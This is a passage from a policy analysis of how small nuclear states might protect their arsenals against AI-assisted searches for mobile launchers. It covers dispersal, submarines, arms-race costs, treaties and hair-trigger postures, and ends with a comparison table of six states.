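Better AI could change that result for Pakistan. If the software mistook only one vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher, the same search would turn up about 20 false targets along with the ten real ones, few enough to attack them all. Clary calculates that in China, which has far more vehicles, the same accuracy would produce on the order of 100 false targets for every real one. North Korea has much less traffic than Pakistan, so its launchers would be the easiest to pick out.

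An attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircrews saw 42 launches of Iraqi Scud missiles but were able to attack in only eight cases, and may not have destroyed any launchers. Clary estimates that keeping an aircraft within four minutes of every point in North Korea would take 11 on patrol and 33 more in transit or on the ground. The same coverage of Pakistan would take 80 and 240, and those 320 aircraft would be nearly half of India's ground-attack force. Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers in June 2025 went much better than the Scud hunt, but it took days and depended on control of the air. A nuclear state could fire its remaining missiles in that time.

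Dispersal has its own drawbacks. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that loading and moving weapons early in a crisis may look like preparation for an attack. It also gives officers more influence when information is worst, which makes the crisis harder to de-escalate. A state can reduce these dangers by often moving empty launchers and decoys in peacetime, so that movement alone does not cause alarm.

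Submarines avoid most of this, but they don't suit every state. Clary thinks India could conceivably track Pakistan's submarines. The naval analyst Owen Cote, whom he cites, considers that unlikely and expects missile submarines to be quite safe unless the United States is hunting them. The United States would hunt North Korea's submarines. In 2022 North Korea had one experimental missile submarine, while the United States had nearly 70 nuclear-powered attack submarines. The seas around North Korea also border South Korea and Japan.

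Hardening has lost much of its value against accurate nuclear warheads, but a deep enough bunker may still force an attacker to use a nuclear weapon. That matters to a small state whose enemy hopes to disarm it with conventional missiles alone. Using a nuclear weapon would do the attacker more political damage and leave less doubt that the victim would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Waiting for days is the simplest safeguard against false alarms, but a state can safely wait only if its weapons are already hidden. For decades, China planned to retaliate after such a delay, and Narang describes reports that its crews practised fitting warheads under simulated nuclear attack. Its plan depended on the view that retaliation had to be plausible but not immediate. A small state that took the same view would need to persuade its enemy that surviving crews could assemble and fire a weapon a week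 after an attack.

### Would an AI lead make this a losing race?

Clary thinks hiding weapons is so much cheaper than finding them that a state can protect its arsenal while spending far less than the state hunting for it. Pimpale argues the opposite for a state far behind in AI. Such a state could build more silos, submarines and launchers and raise its alert level, which would work for a while. But if AI-assisted engineering cut the leading state's costs tenfold, each new weapon might cost the weaker state more than the leader would pay to counter it.

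Pimpale compares the cost of expensive weapons with that of the missiles and interceptors that defeat them, while Clary mostly counts the cost of sheds, nets and dummies. Suppose a decoy and its shelter cost $200,000 and the missile that destroys them costs $1 million. The attacker spends five times as much as the defender. If the missile's price falls to $100,000, the defender spends twice as much as the attacker, so a tenfold fall could reverse Clary's result as well. The defender could respond with cheaper decoys, since a painted frame under a tarpaulin needs almost no engineering, whereas a missile still needs an engine and a guidance system. Clary wrote before anyone had proposed such a fall in costs, but Pimpale's tenfold figure is a forecast for the mid-2030s, so Clary's view is the safer guide for the next few years.

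For a small state to face a losing arms race, its enemy must also have a lead over it in AI. The United States has one over North Korea. India has no comparable lead over Pakistan, and both could buy or copy similar software. An arms race between them would be expensive, but neither would face a rival whose costs were ten times lower.

Pimpale's second option is to narrow or close the gap itself. A state could disrupt the leader's chip supply, poison its training data or sabotage its training runs. He thinks physical attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war, and that all these measures work only before the lead becomes large. For a small nuclear state, sabotage looks unwise because it would provoke the country it fears most, and a delay of a few months would not make its own launchers harder to find. Britain and France can do better by sharing in American technology,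 which Pakistan and North Korea cannot expect to do.

The third option is a treaty limiting surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign, because only the weaker side would gain. He probably underestimates the leader's stake, since a small state might answer the threat with predelegation or an automatic system, and a mistaken launch could then hit the leader or its allies. That gives the leader some reason to accept limits, though not much if it believes its missile defences would stop the few missiles launched.

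Smaller steps require less trust. In McAllister and colleagues, Narang suggested that the United States, or more plausibly China, could give Pakistan modern coded locks and safety procedures. These would reduce accidents and unauthorised use while leaving Pakistan's deterrent intact. He also pointed out that Indian plans for a quick conventional invasion push Pakistan towards riskier nuclear arrangements, so India could reduce the danger to itself by dropping those plans.

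### When a hair trigger becomes attractive

Whether a small state would adopt one of these postures depends mostly on how easily an enemy could destroy its weapons, whether warning would arrive in time, how exposed its leaders are, and whether it can afford anything better.

| State | Could an enemy destroy the weapons? | Usable missile warning | Are the leaders exposed? | Other options | Likely choice |
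|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not while its submarine stays hidden | Not needed | Yes | A second submarine at sea | Keep the letters |
| France | Not while its submarine stays hidden | Not needed | Yes | A second submarine at sea | Succession, perhaps with sealed orders |
| Israel | No present enemy could | Almost none against Iran | Yes | Submarines, missile defence, American help | Little change unless Iran gets the bomb |
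| India | Possibly, while warheads are in storage | None against Pakistan, little against China | Yes | Submarines, a large territory, money | Readier missiles under central control |
| Pakistan | Possibly in storage, much less once dispersed | None against India | Yes | Dispersal, decoys, some submarines | Delegation early in a crisis |
| North Korea | Yes, more than the others | None against nearby forces | Yes | Few | Delegation, or orders to fire if the centre falls |

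Launch on warning appeals to a state with vulnerable weapons but good warning, and none of the six small states fits that description. China comes closest, which is one reason its example may mislead smaller states. A government might still buy the equipment for prestige, or because it overestimated how much time it would have to respond.

Predelegation and automation are attractive when a strike could kill a state's leaders but leave it with usable weapons. A government will lean towards predelegation if it trusts its officers and towards automation if it fears them.

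When all four conditions are bad, none of the three postures helps much. Warning comes too late, and few weapons survive for a subordinate or a machine to fire. The remaining option is to strike first, which North Korea's 2022 law already allows. Better AI for finding launchers would do the most harm here, because it could make North Korea's dispersal and decoys less effective when the country has little else to rely on.

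Washington and Seoul could try to make Kim feel less exposed by promising not to attack North Korea's command system unless it used nuclear weapons first. That would remove one of the reasons he has given for the automatic clause. But Seoul would have to give up part of Kill Chain, and Kim might not believe the promise after Khamenei's death.
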